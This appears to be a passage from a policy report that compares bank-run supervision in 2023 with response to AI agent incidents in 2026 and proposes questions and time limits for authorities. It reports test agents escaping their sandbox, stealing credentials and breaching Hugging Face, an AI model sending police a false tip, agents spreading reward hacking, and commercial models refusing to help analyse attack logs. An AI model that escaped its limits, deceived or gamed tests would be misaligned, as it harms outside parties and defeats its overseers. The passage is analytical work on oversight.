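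*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) uses payment records to identify the banks that suffered runs in March 2023. Most of its evidence comes from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks, which handled over 750,000 transfers worth more than $4 trillion on an average day in late 2022. The researchers could see each transfer's time, amount, sending bank and receiving bank, but not which customer had ordered it.

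Payments vary a lot from day to day, so a large outflow does not prove that a bank is in trouble. The researchers therefore compared each bank's daily net outflow (payments sent minus payments received) with its own history. They counted a run if the outflow on any day from 9 to 14 March exceeded five standard deviations, a measure of how much the figure normally varies.

Suppose a bank's payments in and out usually balance, with a standard deviation of $40 million. A net outflow of $100 million would be 2.5 standard deviations, which is high but could come from one customer buying a building. Anything above $200 million would count as a run. At a bank ten times the size, with swings ten times as large, the threshold would be $2 billion.

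By this test 22 banks suffered a run, although only SVB and Signature failed that weekend. Some lost 10% of their assets in one day. Nineteen of the 22 had a run on Monday 13 March, after the government had promised to protect all deposits at the two failed banks. The outflows stopped on Tuesday, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2024). A weekly report could therefore have missed the worst of the run.

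Share prices would have been a poor substitute. Thirty banks' shares fell by more than 20%, but only nine of those banks had a run. An alarm based on that fall would also have missed 13 banks that had runs, including four with no publicly traded shares.

The payment records also contained strong clues about who was withdrawing money. The value of payments out of the run banks rose much more than their number, which suggests a few large depositors. Cipriani and colleagues checked a separate system used for smaller payments, such as household bills, and found almost nothing unusual on the days of the runs. Much of the money went to the largest banks. On Monday those banks cut their payments to the run banks and to no others, probably because the incoming money had shown them which banks were in difficulty.

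The banks' internal records later confirmed most of this. In May 2026 the FDIC (2026) published *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, a staff study of individual transactions at SVB, Signature and First Republic, which also failed in spring 2023. Banking Dive reports that 74% of the largest depositors ran at SVB, 65% at Signature and 74% at First Republic. The largest depositors were those with at least $49 million at SVB, but only $6 million at First Republic. Fully insured households mostly stayed. According to American Banker, the vast majority of the money left by wire, which is why a record of wire payments captured the runs so well.

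The payments study is limited evidence about live monitoring because the researchers already knew which week to examine. An official watching the same data every day would face false alarms in ordinary weeks, such as those caused by a company paying for a takeover. The test also covers only 663 of the 4,463 banks in the original sample, because most of the others make too few payments for an unusual day to stand out.

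Even so, the Federal Reserve was recording these payments as they happened, without asking the banks to report anything. Signature's managers could not work out how much money was leaving, but every payment they sent went through a system run by someone else. Supervisors can use records from an outside system like this to decide which banks to call first and to check whether their answers are plausible, though the records don't show why the money is moving or how much a bank has left to pledge.

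AI has no single equivalent of Fedwire. A cloud host can see a jump in a customer's computing use, a payment company can see unusual spending by agents, and a website operator can see a flood of requests. Each could raise an alarm without the developer's help, but perhaps none could tell which model was responsible. Some companies that appear neutral also have a stake in which model is identified. Google, for instance, both develops models and rents out the data centres that run them.

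### Whether supervisors lacked information or action

There is a strong argument that supervisors already knew enough about SVB to act but failed to do so. The Federal Reserve issued six findings about the bank's liquidity management on 2 November 2021, sixteen months before the run. On 1 December 2022, the bank's supervisors told senior officials in a memo that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion so far that year, and that the bank might have to sell securities at a loss if the withdrawals continued. At the end of 2022, the bank still had 31 open findings of various kinds.

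Supervisors were slow to respond. In autumn 2021 the supervisory team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient, but officials decided they did not yet have enough support, partly because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. Supervisors lowered the rating in August 2022 and then planned an informal enforcement agreement, which was still a draft when the bank failed almost seven months later. In its review, the Federal Reserve called its own approach "too deliberative". Staff said in interviews that they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before criticising a bank.

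Kupiec (2023) went further, arguing in Senate testimony that SVB's regular public returns were enough to reveal its condition. In his view, they showed by early March 2023 that the bank was probably insolvent at market prices and in danger of a run. On this account, supervisors needed neither faster data nor complex stress tests.

The FDIC had rated Signature's liquidity as needing improvement since 2019 but kept rating its management as satisfactory until 11 March 2023, the day before the bank closed. The agency admits that it could have acted sooner. In its New York office, an average of 40% of the posts for examining large banks had been vacant or temporarily filled since 2020.

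The argument looks right for SVB. Supervisors might have made the bank safer in 2021 or 2022, but hourly data could not have helped it find $142 billion for its customers on the day. Knowing sooner on Thursday would mainly have given officials more time to arrange an orderly closure and warn others.

But supervisors can know that a bank is weak without knowing when it will suffer a run. Cipriani and colleagues found that many banks escaped runs entirely despite having worse balance sheets than the banks that suffered them. Supervisors could have listed the weak banks months earlier and still not known on Monday which of them were losing deposits. The government also had to judge over the weekend how far the panic might spread. According to the GAO, the government's decision to protect all deposits at the two failed banks drew on public financial filings and the views of outside parties such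 as asset managers.

Better data would therefore have solved only one of the supervisors' two problems. Faster figures could even delay decisions further if officials treat each new figure as a reason to wait for the next. Officials can reduce that risk by settling beforehand what evidence is enough for each step. If an authority finds weaknesses in how a developer monitors its agents, it should insist on repairs immediately. It will also need live information if one of those agents causes harm before the repairs are finished.

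### Reporting since 2023

Harris began enhanced supervision of New York's riskier banks during the weekend of the runs, and in May 2023 she told the Senate that the DFS was still checking their liquidity every day. The DFS also said it would consider exercises in which banks have to produce accurate financial data quickly under pressure, which banks had not tested in their long-standing exercises for large losses.

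In July 2023, federal regulators issued guidance that encouraged, but did not require, banks to prepare to use the discount window by pledging collateral ahead of time and testing the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve's Discount Window* reports that 3,900 of 4,824 banks had signed up by the end of that year, but only 1,996 had pledged any collateral. More than half of the banks would have had to start pledging collateral during a run.

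In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Cipriani and colleagues add that some of the money left the banking system altogether instead of moving to larger banks. The FDIC's study shows supervisors, day by day, who left each failed bank, but it was published more than three years after the runs. Graham, in *The FDIC should release more data on deposit behavior during bank runs*, has asked the agency to publish the underlying data. He argues that regulators still push banks towards some of the least stable kinds of funding.

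New York's daily checks are clearly better than monthly reports, but they would not have caught the start of the run on Signature. Supervisors would have had Thursday's figures on Friday morning, and the bank lost a fifth of its deposits that afternoon.

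## What was known, by whom and when in the AI incidents of 2026

In March 2023, supervisors at least knew which bank was in trouble. In July 2026, the AI hosting company Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. OpenAI was running the agents but did not know they had attacked anyone. It contacted Hugging Face about the attack three days before the two companies realised they were investigating the same event.

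Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had reached systems outside the company, including some that run Hugging Face's live service. Most of the exact times come from OpenAI's 26 August technical report on the incident, which uses UTC.

| When (UTC) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | |
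| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to a test and advised that nobody needed to stop it | |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders opened a security incident after an internal service failed | |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reached the internet again, with no alarm on record | |
| 11 July, 04:38, to 13 July, 14:14 | No alarm on record | Agents were active in its live systems until staff cut them off |
| 16 July | | Announced an attack by an AI agent, model unknown |
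| 17 July | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data | |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert led responders to the test, and at 17:37 they began stopping it | |
| 20 July | Found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and got in touch | Replied that it had already revoked two of them |
| 21 July | Announced that its agents were responsible | |
| 23 to 29 July | Shut down the models involved | Published a detailed timeline on 27 July |

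### Three warnings before the breach

Several people at OpenAI, including the team that noticed the agents' messages in May, saw part of the problem before any agent entered Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the messages or understand why they mattered.

On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and worked out that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move around the network. They advised that the test could continue. Anyone watching such a test expects to see hacking, which probably made it hard to tell an agent doing its task from one exceeding its limits.

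The agents' activity crashed the same internal service on 4 July. The next day responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials (passwords and access keys) and had a rebuilt version running within five and a half hours of opening the incident. Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July, 52 hours after responders opened the incident and at most about a day after testing resumed.

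Stopping the test on 27 June might therefore not have prevented the breach. OpenAI did interrupt testing in early July, but it resumed after repairing the flaw it had found, and the agents found another. Only someone comparing the observations from May, June and July would have seen that the agents kept looking for ways out. Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that the company accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

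### Hugging Face's weekend

The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's live systems early on Saturday 11 July. The last action investigators recovered came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face therefore took at most 57.5 hours to notice and end the intrusion.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI-assisted software that sorts real security signals from daily noise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. It could have caught the intrusion sooner. Several layers of security software produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend may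 have slowed its response.

The volume of activity made this harder. On the Saturday alone, the agents took 7,677 recorded actions, an average of one every 11 seconds. In a passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face explained that most of the campaign's actions failed. The few that worked were therefore hard to pick out among the thousands that failed.

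Once Hugging Face had the agents' action log, which held more than 17,000 events, its staff used their own AI agents to reconstruct the sequence, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the days the company would normally have expected. Its later account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), put the count at about 17,600 actions. The reconstruction depended on some luck, because the agents had left logs on a machine outside both companies and Hugging Face's staff managed to retrieve them while fighting the intrusion.

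The first AI models that Hugging Face tried for the analysis refused to help, because the requests contained real attack commands and the safety filters on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. An authority that plans to analyse logs with AI could meet the same refusals and would do better to find this out before an incident.

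From all this, Hugging Face could tell what the intruder had done, but not who was running it. In its notice on 16 July, it could not say which model was behind the attack, or even whether a company was hosting the model or someone was running a downloaded copy.

### One incident, two investigations

OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether its data was at risk. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this under 16 July, based on a conference talk that OpenAI gave in August.) OpenAI was asking as a customer and had no reason yet to ask anything else about the attack. Hugging Face's investigation turned up the address of an OpenAI server, but it is unclear whether anyone at Hugging Face had noticed this by 17 July.

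At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity in its internal research systems. Responders linked the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the test at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. Meanwhile, the agents went further into OpenAI's systems. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. At 16:48 one of them created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

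On 20 July responders examined files that the agents had stored in somebody else's account on an outside service. They found Hugging Face credentials there and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. It had also come across the same outside account and the address of the OpenAI server. Both companies had records of the same credentials, but neither could see that the records matched until someone compared them.

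OpenAI told the public the next day, but it took longer to find everything it had to switch off. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model, and on 29 July it shut down another copy from the same family that it had since found. A developer with a complete register of its unreleased versions would have known about that copy on the first day.

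### Where the accounts differ

For several weeks, the account from Hugging Face, the victim, was more detailed than OpenAI's. In late July, Fortune (2026) described a 23-page technical report from Hugging Face and a seven-bullet update from OpenAI. OpenAI published its full report 36 days after its first announcement.

Reuters published a less flattering account in July, citing people familiar with the investigation. According to Paganini's summary, *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* (2026), OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and OpenAI and Hugging Face first discussed the attack on or around 20 July. OpenAI replied that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. Its technical report dates the first contact to 17 July and the evidence of a link to 20 July. The dates for first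 contact may differ only because OpenAI's report counts a routine customer enquiry.

Reuters wrote that at least a week had passed between the first troubling behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that it was responsible. The dates in OpenAI's own report reflect worse on the company, because they show that 23 days passed between the June alert and the match on 20 July.

The known starting point changed again in September. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), another Reuters story, cites researchers who found that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI had already reported that agents used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, but said it had no evidence connecting this to the July breach. Even if the two are unconnected, agents were misusing Hugging Face accounts 55 days before the match.

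Hugging Face also revised its account, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists the corrections. The company clarified that the campaign lasted about four and a half days and that the agents spent about two and a half of those inside its systems. It first wrote that the five customer datasets the agents had opened contained solutions to the tests. On 30 July, three days after publishing this, it changed the text to say only that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection. An official who had copied the first version into a briefing would have had to correct the briefing the same week.

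The only outside review so far is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and they published on the same day as OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face's July accounts had described a single agent or agent system, so the public did not learn how many agents there were until 37 days after the companies had matched their evidence.

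OpenAI and Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how it was scored. If Wijk and colleagues are right, responders who relied on the companies' explanation to predict where the agents would go next could have looked in the wrong place.

The review cannot settle the question of delays, however. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and the researchers relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The dates of the breach are well supported because Hugging Face had its own logs. The evidence for what OpenAI's staff saw and decided in June and July is mostly OpenAI's word, although the company hired the security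 firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

### What the authorities knew

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, and according to Reuters, the FBI heard about it well before OpenAI noticed it. For at least four days, federal investigators could have known that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, but the company could not tell them whose agent it was. OpenAI's technical report does not give a date on which OpenAI told any government body about the attack.

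State officials became involved much later. Sabin reports that several attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the last week of August, about five weeks after the disclosure.

Few developers could have been running agents this capable, so an authority with working contact numbers for them could have asked each one on 16 July whether the activity was theirs. OpenAI might have said no, because its alert came three days later. But the question would have given its staff a reason to search their logs, which already held the evidence from the previous week.

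### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers to check their records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and on 30 July it disclosed the previously mentioned intrusions at three organisations. Meta made a similar admission within weeks. Anthropic later searched a much larger set of records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts the total at four incidents, or about one for every 120 million transcripts.

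These incidents started differently from OpenAI's, in that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. An alarm designed to detect agents breaking out would probably not have gone off, because the models could reach the internet without breaking out.

The cases that Anthropic disclosed in October did not involve hacking. The Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a job in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. While doing this on 18 July, it sent the Philadelphia police the false tip mentioned earlier, through a website about unsolved murders. According to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026), the model posed as someone who might know something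 about the case.

Anthropic found the false homicide tip in late September and told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, 81 days after its model sent it. The 7 October date comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources, though *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports this second-hand.

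The record of the tip already existed when Anthropic announced the results of its first review on 30 July. But that review covered cybersecurity tests, and the tip came from a different kind of work, which may be why it went unnoticed for two more months. The police had a copy for all 81 days, but the website is meant for tips from strangers, so this one may not have stood out.

The same disclosure also covered 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website. Measuring the delays would require knowing when the model filed the forms and when Anthropic found them. The State Department probably faced a similar difficulty, because many people start a visa form and never finish it.

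### Which delay dominated

For OpenAI, the answer depends on which alert counts as the first alarm, so the table shows both results. It also includes the false tip, for which "late September" means 21 to 30 September.

| Case | Detection | Recognition | Notification | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, counting from the agents' takeover of an internal service on 26 June | 4 to 28 hours | 23 days | Same day to Hugging Face, next day to the public | 5.5 hours from the 19 July alert to stopping the first runs |
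| OpenAI, counting from outside access on 8 July | 11.5 days | 12 to 36 hours | As above | As above |
| Anthropic's false tip | 65 to 74 days | Probably short, since the record identified the model | 7 to 16 days | Nothing left to stop |

There is a fair case for counting from 8 July. The agents that breached Hugging Face used a different flaw from the one responders repaired on 5 July, and the breach had not yet happened in June, so nobody could have recognised it then. On this view, OpenAI's main failure was in detection, because its agents were outside for eleven and a half days before an alarm led anyone to them.

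Counting from June seems to better reflect what went wrong, though. The June alert concerned the same test and the same internal service, and on-call staff correctly worked out what the agents were doing. But they didn't know that another team had seen similar behaviour in May, and they may also have lacked a rule requiring them to stop the test anyway. Having someone responsible for connecting the existing alerts would have helped more than adding new ones. Recognising the problem was therefore the longest delay at OpenAI.

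In the false tip case, detection took between 80% and 91% of the 81 days. Notification was also slower than it should have been. Anthropic took at least a week to tell the police about a single web form, whereas OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion within two and a half days but took about another week to learn whose agents were responsible. This was its longest delay, but it did little further damage to Hugging Face, which had already locked the agents out. The delay harmed OpenAI more, because ExploitGym was still running on 19 July, when agents read the 956 secrets.

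## Listing the questions to answer and setting a time limit for each

Hugging Face locked the agents out of its systems without knowing who operated them. To do this, it needed to know which accounts and credentials they were using, and it could find these in its own records. The operator's name mattered for a different decision, stopping the agents at their source, which only OpenAI could do. An authority can save time by starting from the decisions it may face and asking first for the facts that could change them.

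A question passes this test if a different answer would lead somebody to act differently. The motive of OpenAI's agents mattered while responders were using it to guess where the agents would go next, but responders could investigate it later once the agents had nowhere left to go.

The economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) give a reason to doubt that anyone can list the questions in advance. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, they argue that every financial crisis differs in its details, so regulators generally learn which data are most useful only afterwards. In 2008, for example, it mattered a great deal which slices of bundled subprime mortgages the banks had kept, but hardly anyone could have picked it out beforehand from countless other signals.

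But their argument is mainly about foreseeing a crisis. After an alarm, an authority has to decide whom to call, what to stop and whom to warn, whatever the cause. Signature's supervisors knew which figures they wanted, but the bank could not produce them. The objection is still a good reason to leave space on the form for observations that fit none of the questions.

The time limits below run from the first alarm. They are rough proposals for an incident that does more damage every hour.

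| Question | Decision it serves | Who holds the answer | Form of the answer | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | Whether to call people in | Whoever raised the alarm, and one independent source | Yes, no or probably, with the observation behind it | 15 minutes |
| Which model and version? | Whom to ring, and what to stop | Developer, or a business customer that logs it | A version code, or a shortlist | 1 hour for a shortlist, 1 day for confirmation |
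| Is it still running, and where? | Whether to stop it before investigating further | Operator, developer and cloud host | Number of live copies at each site, and the time of the count | 30 minutes, then hourly |
| What can it reach? | Which passwords to cancel and which networks to isolate | Operator | A list of accounts and tools, the most dangerous first | 1 hour |
| Who is harmed? | Whom to warn or help | Victims, business customers and sector regulators | Names of those in danger, and a range for the total | 1 hour for danger to life, 1 day for the total |
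| Is it spreading? | Whether to contain it at one site or everywhere | Operator, developer and victims | Two counts made in the same way, an hour apart | 2 hours, then hourly |
| Can it be stopped, and at what cost? | Which step to take | Developer, cloud host and critical customers | Options, how long each takes, and what else would fail | 1 hour for one workable option |
| Is anyone else seeing it? | Whether to warn others and join up the inquiries | Other developers, hosts and foreign authorities | Matching addresses, credentials or methods | 1 hour to ask, 1 day for full replies |

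Applying a complicated definition of an incident can take up the first 15 minutes. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, a collection of policy work from an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a company under cyberattack, where the attackers have longer to do harm if staff are slow to decide whether the event counts as an incident. At this stage, any event that nobody can explain as routine should count.

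Asking what an agent can reach is usually more useful than asking what it is trying to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) focuses on a system's intended use and surroundings because researchers still have limited understanding of how its capabilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control. An operator can list an agent's passwords in minutes, but in the OpenAI case the companies and outside reviewers still disagreed about the agents' aims weeks later.

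The count of live copies has to include any that the agent made itself. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to map the channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run the model unmonitored. Without that map, the operator could miss copies the agent made.

Officials who lack these answers may shut down more than necessary. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation that fails to understand the scope of an incident could suspend a whole system unnecessarily.

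The column on who holds each answer is the least certain. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, describes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until that work is done, an authority would do well to put each urgent question to two parties at once.

The last question also needs a separate channel. Slides from the same workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formal reports to a public body from an ongoing exchange between developers, researchers and governments. Formal reports would not have helped on 16 July, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report.

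### The time condition

An answer is useful only while somebody can still act on it. Responders succeed if

detection + recognition + notification + decision + time to act < time to serious or irreversible harm

The time to act runs from the first practical step until it takes effect. The time to harm starts when the incident begins, so some of it has passed before anyone notices.

Suppose a company's agent controls the cooling in 40 cold stores, where different owners keep vaccines. At 02:00 one winter night, without being told to, it switches off the cooling in all of them to save electricity. The vaccines will spoil after eight hours, at 10:00.

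At 05:00 a guard notices that one store is warm. Engineers suspect a power fault and don't find the agent's commands until 07:30. By 09:00 the company has told every owner, and by 10:00 they have agreed to switch the agent off and control the temperature by hand. Staff get the cooling running again at 11:00. The response takes nine hours, so the vaccines spoil an hour before it is complete.

The company could shorten each stage, at very different prices.

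| Stage | Hours | Improvement | Hours saved | Yearly cost | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | A separate thermometer with an alarm in every store | 2.5 | $80,000 | $32,000 |
| Recognition | 2.5 | A night engineer who can read the agent's log | 1.5 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Notification | 1.5 | A drafted message and a tested list of numbers | 1.25 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
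| Decision | 1 | A written rule that the duty manager may switch the agent off | 0.75 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Acting | 1 | A remote control that restarts the cooling without the agent | 0.75 | $60,000 | $80,000 |

The drafted message alone would cut the total to 7.75 hours and save the vaccines with 15 minutes to spare. Adding the written rule for another $3,000 would widen the margin to an hour. Detection and recognition take longest, but shortening them first would be expensive here.

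In summer the stores warm up faster, and the vaccines spoil after five hours. With only the message and the rule, the response would take seven hours. Adding the thermometers is the cheapest way to meet the five-hour limit, and it brings the total down to 4.5 hours.

An easy improvement also has to apply to a stage long enough to matter. A message drafted in advance could not have made the response to Anthropic's false tip timely, because the tip went undetected for more than two months.

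The thermometers would also give false alarms. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that a supervisor who tried to watch every threat in a complex system would receive a very large number of alerts, most of them false. If each of the 40 thermometers wrongly went off one night in a hundred, false alarms would wake somebody about one night in three. If the company responded only when alarms went off at two or more stores on the same night, independent faults would wake somebody about one night in sixteen. The company would still catch an agent that switched off every store, but it would miss one that switched off a single store.

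It may be easier to lengthen the time to harm than to speed up the response. TinyFish quotes guidance from May 2026 in which six security agencies from five countries, including the US and the UK, urged organisations using agents to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". In the cold stores, a timer outside the agent's control could restart the cooling after an hour. The vaccines would then survive even if nobody noticed the shutdown until morning, unless the agent kept switching the cooling off.

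Some incidents may move too fast for people to take part in the response. Danielsson, in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, expects AI to compress financial crises from days or weeks into minutes or hours. In a panic, the first bank to sell loses least, and AI systems can analyse a shock and trade on it faster than any person. By the time supervisors notice an unusual price movement, much of the money may already have moved. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* observes that existing institutions assume that oversight at human speed is enough.

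If serious harm can occur within ten minutes, people have to choose the response beforehand and let software carry it out. Danielsson suggests automated facilities that could release cash to the market while banks' AI systems are still deciding whether to pull out. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to set out responses to defined scenarios and build the means to enforce them automatically. False alarms are the main danger, so automatic steps should be easy to reverse. Restarting a cold store by mistake wastes some electricity, whereas automatically shutting down a model that hospitals use could put patients at risk.

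### The first hour and the first day

In the first hour, an authority needs enough information to choose a first step. It has to know that the event is probably real, whether the agent is still running, what the agent can reach and whether anyone is in danger. It also needs at least one way to stop the agent. A shortlist of three models that might be running the agent is enough at this point, because somebody can call all three developers.

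Authorities can wait a day for the confirmed version, a full count of victims, the financial cost and an explanation of the agent's behaviour without holding up that step. The evidence for these must be preserved immediately, so the first call to a host or developer should include a request to keep the logs.

Some proposals give developers a day to report everything. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have a developer notify government within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that officials could coordinate an emergency response. A report at the 24-hour limit would have come too late in the cold-store case, where the vaccines spoiled five hours after the first alarm. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately. To do that, a developer needs to know which questions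 to answer first and which it may leave blank.

Not every incident needs this pace. Hoefer dates the 20 incomplete visa applications to May and August, and an extra hour at any stage would not have affected them. When officials cannot yet estimate the time to harm, they should keep to the short limits and relax them once two counts in a row show no growth.

### Reporting uncertainty and correcting mistakes

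Early answers will be incomplete, and the person sending them should make clear what is missing. Suppose all 40 of the cold-store company's stores lost their cooling at 02:00, but staff are still checking them. If the company reports 12 warm stores at 05:40 and 31 at 06:10, an official would reasonably conclude that the problem was spreading fast. Reporting "12 warm out of 12 checked" and "31 warm out of 31 checked" would show that the count rose because staff had visited more stores.

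Each figure should come with the time of the count, its source and how thoroughly it was checked. Without this, "no harm reported" is ambiguous, since it could mean that staff rang every hospital or that they rang none. Words such as "probably" are also ambiguous, because one reader may understand 55% and another 90%. The sender should instead write "about 80% likely to be the same agent" and add what would change the estimate. The sender should also say when the next report will come, so that officials don't keep ringing engineers who are trying to fix the problem.

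Officials need to tell updates from corrections. An update reports a change in events, while a correction withdraws information that was wrong when it was sent. A useful correction gives the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change. It also goes to everyone who received the original, which is easier if reports are numbered. Signature did not explain why it cut its estimate of free securities, so supervisors had little basis for trusting the next figure.

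Whoever receives a correction should check which decisions relied on the old information. If officials left a system running because they believed an agent had no access to it, a correction to the list of passwords the agent has must reach them within minutes. A revised estimate of the financial cost can go into the evening report.

### Telling whether an incident is spreading

Agents can pick up bad behaviour from one another, which makes spread harder to judge. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The study counted agents as cheating if they made the faulty test pass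 anyway.

Only 7% of the agents running the main model cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours but not whether it had been accepted. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

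At that rate, cheating doubled about every two rounds. To convert rounds into hours, an authority would have to ask how often the agents read one another's work. Three rounds take half an hour if the agents do this every ten minutes, but three days if they do it daily.

In one experiment, catching cheats offered limited protection because the examples stayed in the record. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Officials should therefore ask not only whether someone has stopped the first offender, but also what other agents have already read.

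Warnings worked much better if they came early. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when nothing in the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

Starting a new session also reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Ending affected sessions is therefore a promising way to contain this kind of spread, though Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would also work.

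A rising count does not prove that agents are copying one another. In another of the experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Anderson also warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that many copies of a model might go wrong in similar ways. Responders should cut the links between agents if they are copying one another, but this will do little if their behavior has a shared cause. In that case, responders have to change the task or withdraw the model version. Comparing agents that had contact with an offender with those that did not, as Vaid did, helps show whether agents are copying or share a cause.

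Using these percentages as forecasts would be a mistake, because the tasks were all programming problems with a faulty test and the network experiment used a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

In its outside review of the OpenAI incident, METR (2026) found that some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. A blocked attempt can therefore still help other agents, so responders should count attempts as well as successes.

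### Where the comparison with banking fails

Supervisors can measure a bank run by adding up withdrawals and comparing the total with the bank's remaining cash. In an AI incident, adding 3,000 cancelled bookings to 40 cold stores that have warmed up gives a meaningless total, and one stolen password may matter more than the next thousand. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to score the severity of incidents, but list severity scores among the areas for future work.

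Authorities can partly compare different kinds of incidents by the hours left before irreversible harm. An official with one team and two incidents can compare three hours with thirty, even if one incident threatens vaccines and the other threatens bank accounts. But someone has to estimate those hours, whereas a payment system records withdrawals as they happen. The hours also don't show how bad the harm would be, so the official may still be right to send the team to the slower incident.

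Banks also close at weekends, which gave Signature's supervisors time to question its figures before much more money could leave. AI agents keep working through weekends, so in an AI incident somebody has to order a pause, which may itself do damage. The intruders at Hugging Face arrived on a Saturday.

Danielsson and Uthemann's distinction between routine supervision and preventing system-wide crises applies better to AI incidents. In routine supervision, data is plentiful, rules are fairly stable and mistakes do little harm. System-wide crises strike a typical developed country only about one year in 43, and their details differ each time. Authorities will probably see many minor AI incidents before a very serious one, and thresholds that work well for the minor ones may fail for the serious one.

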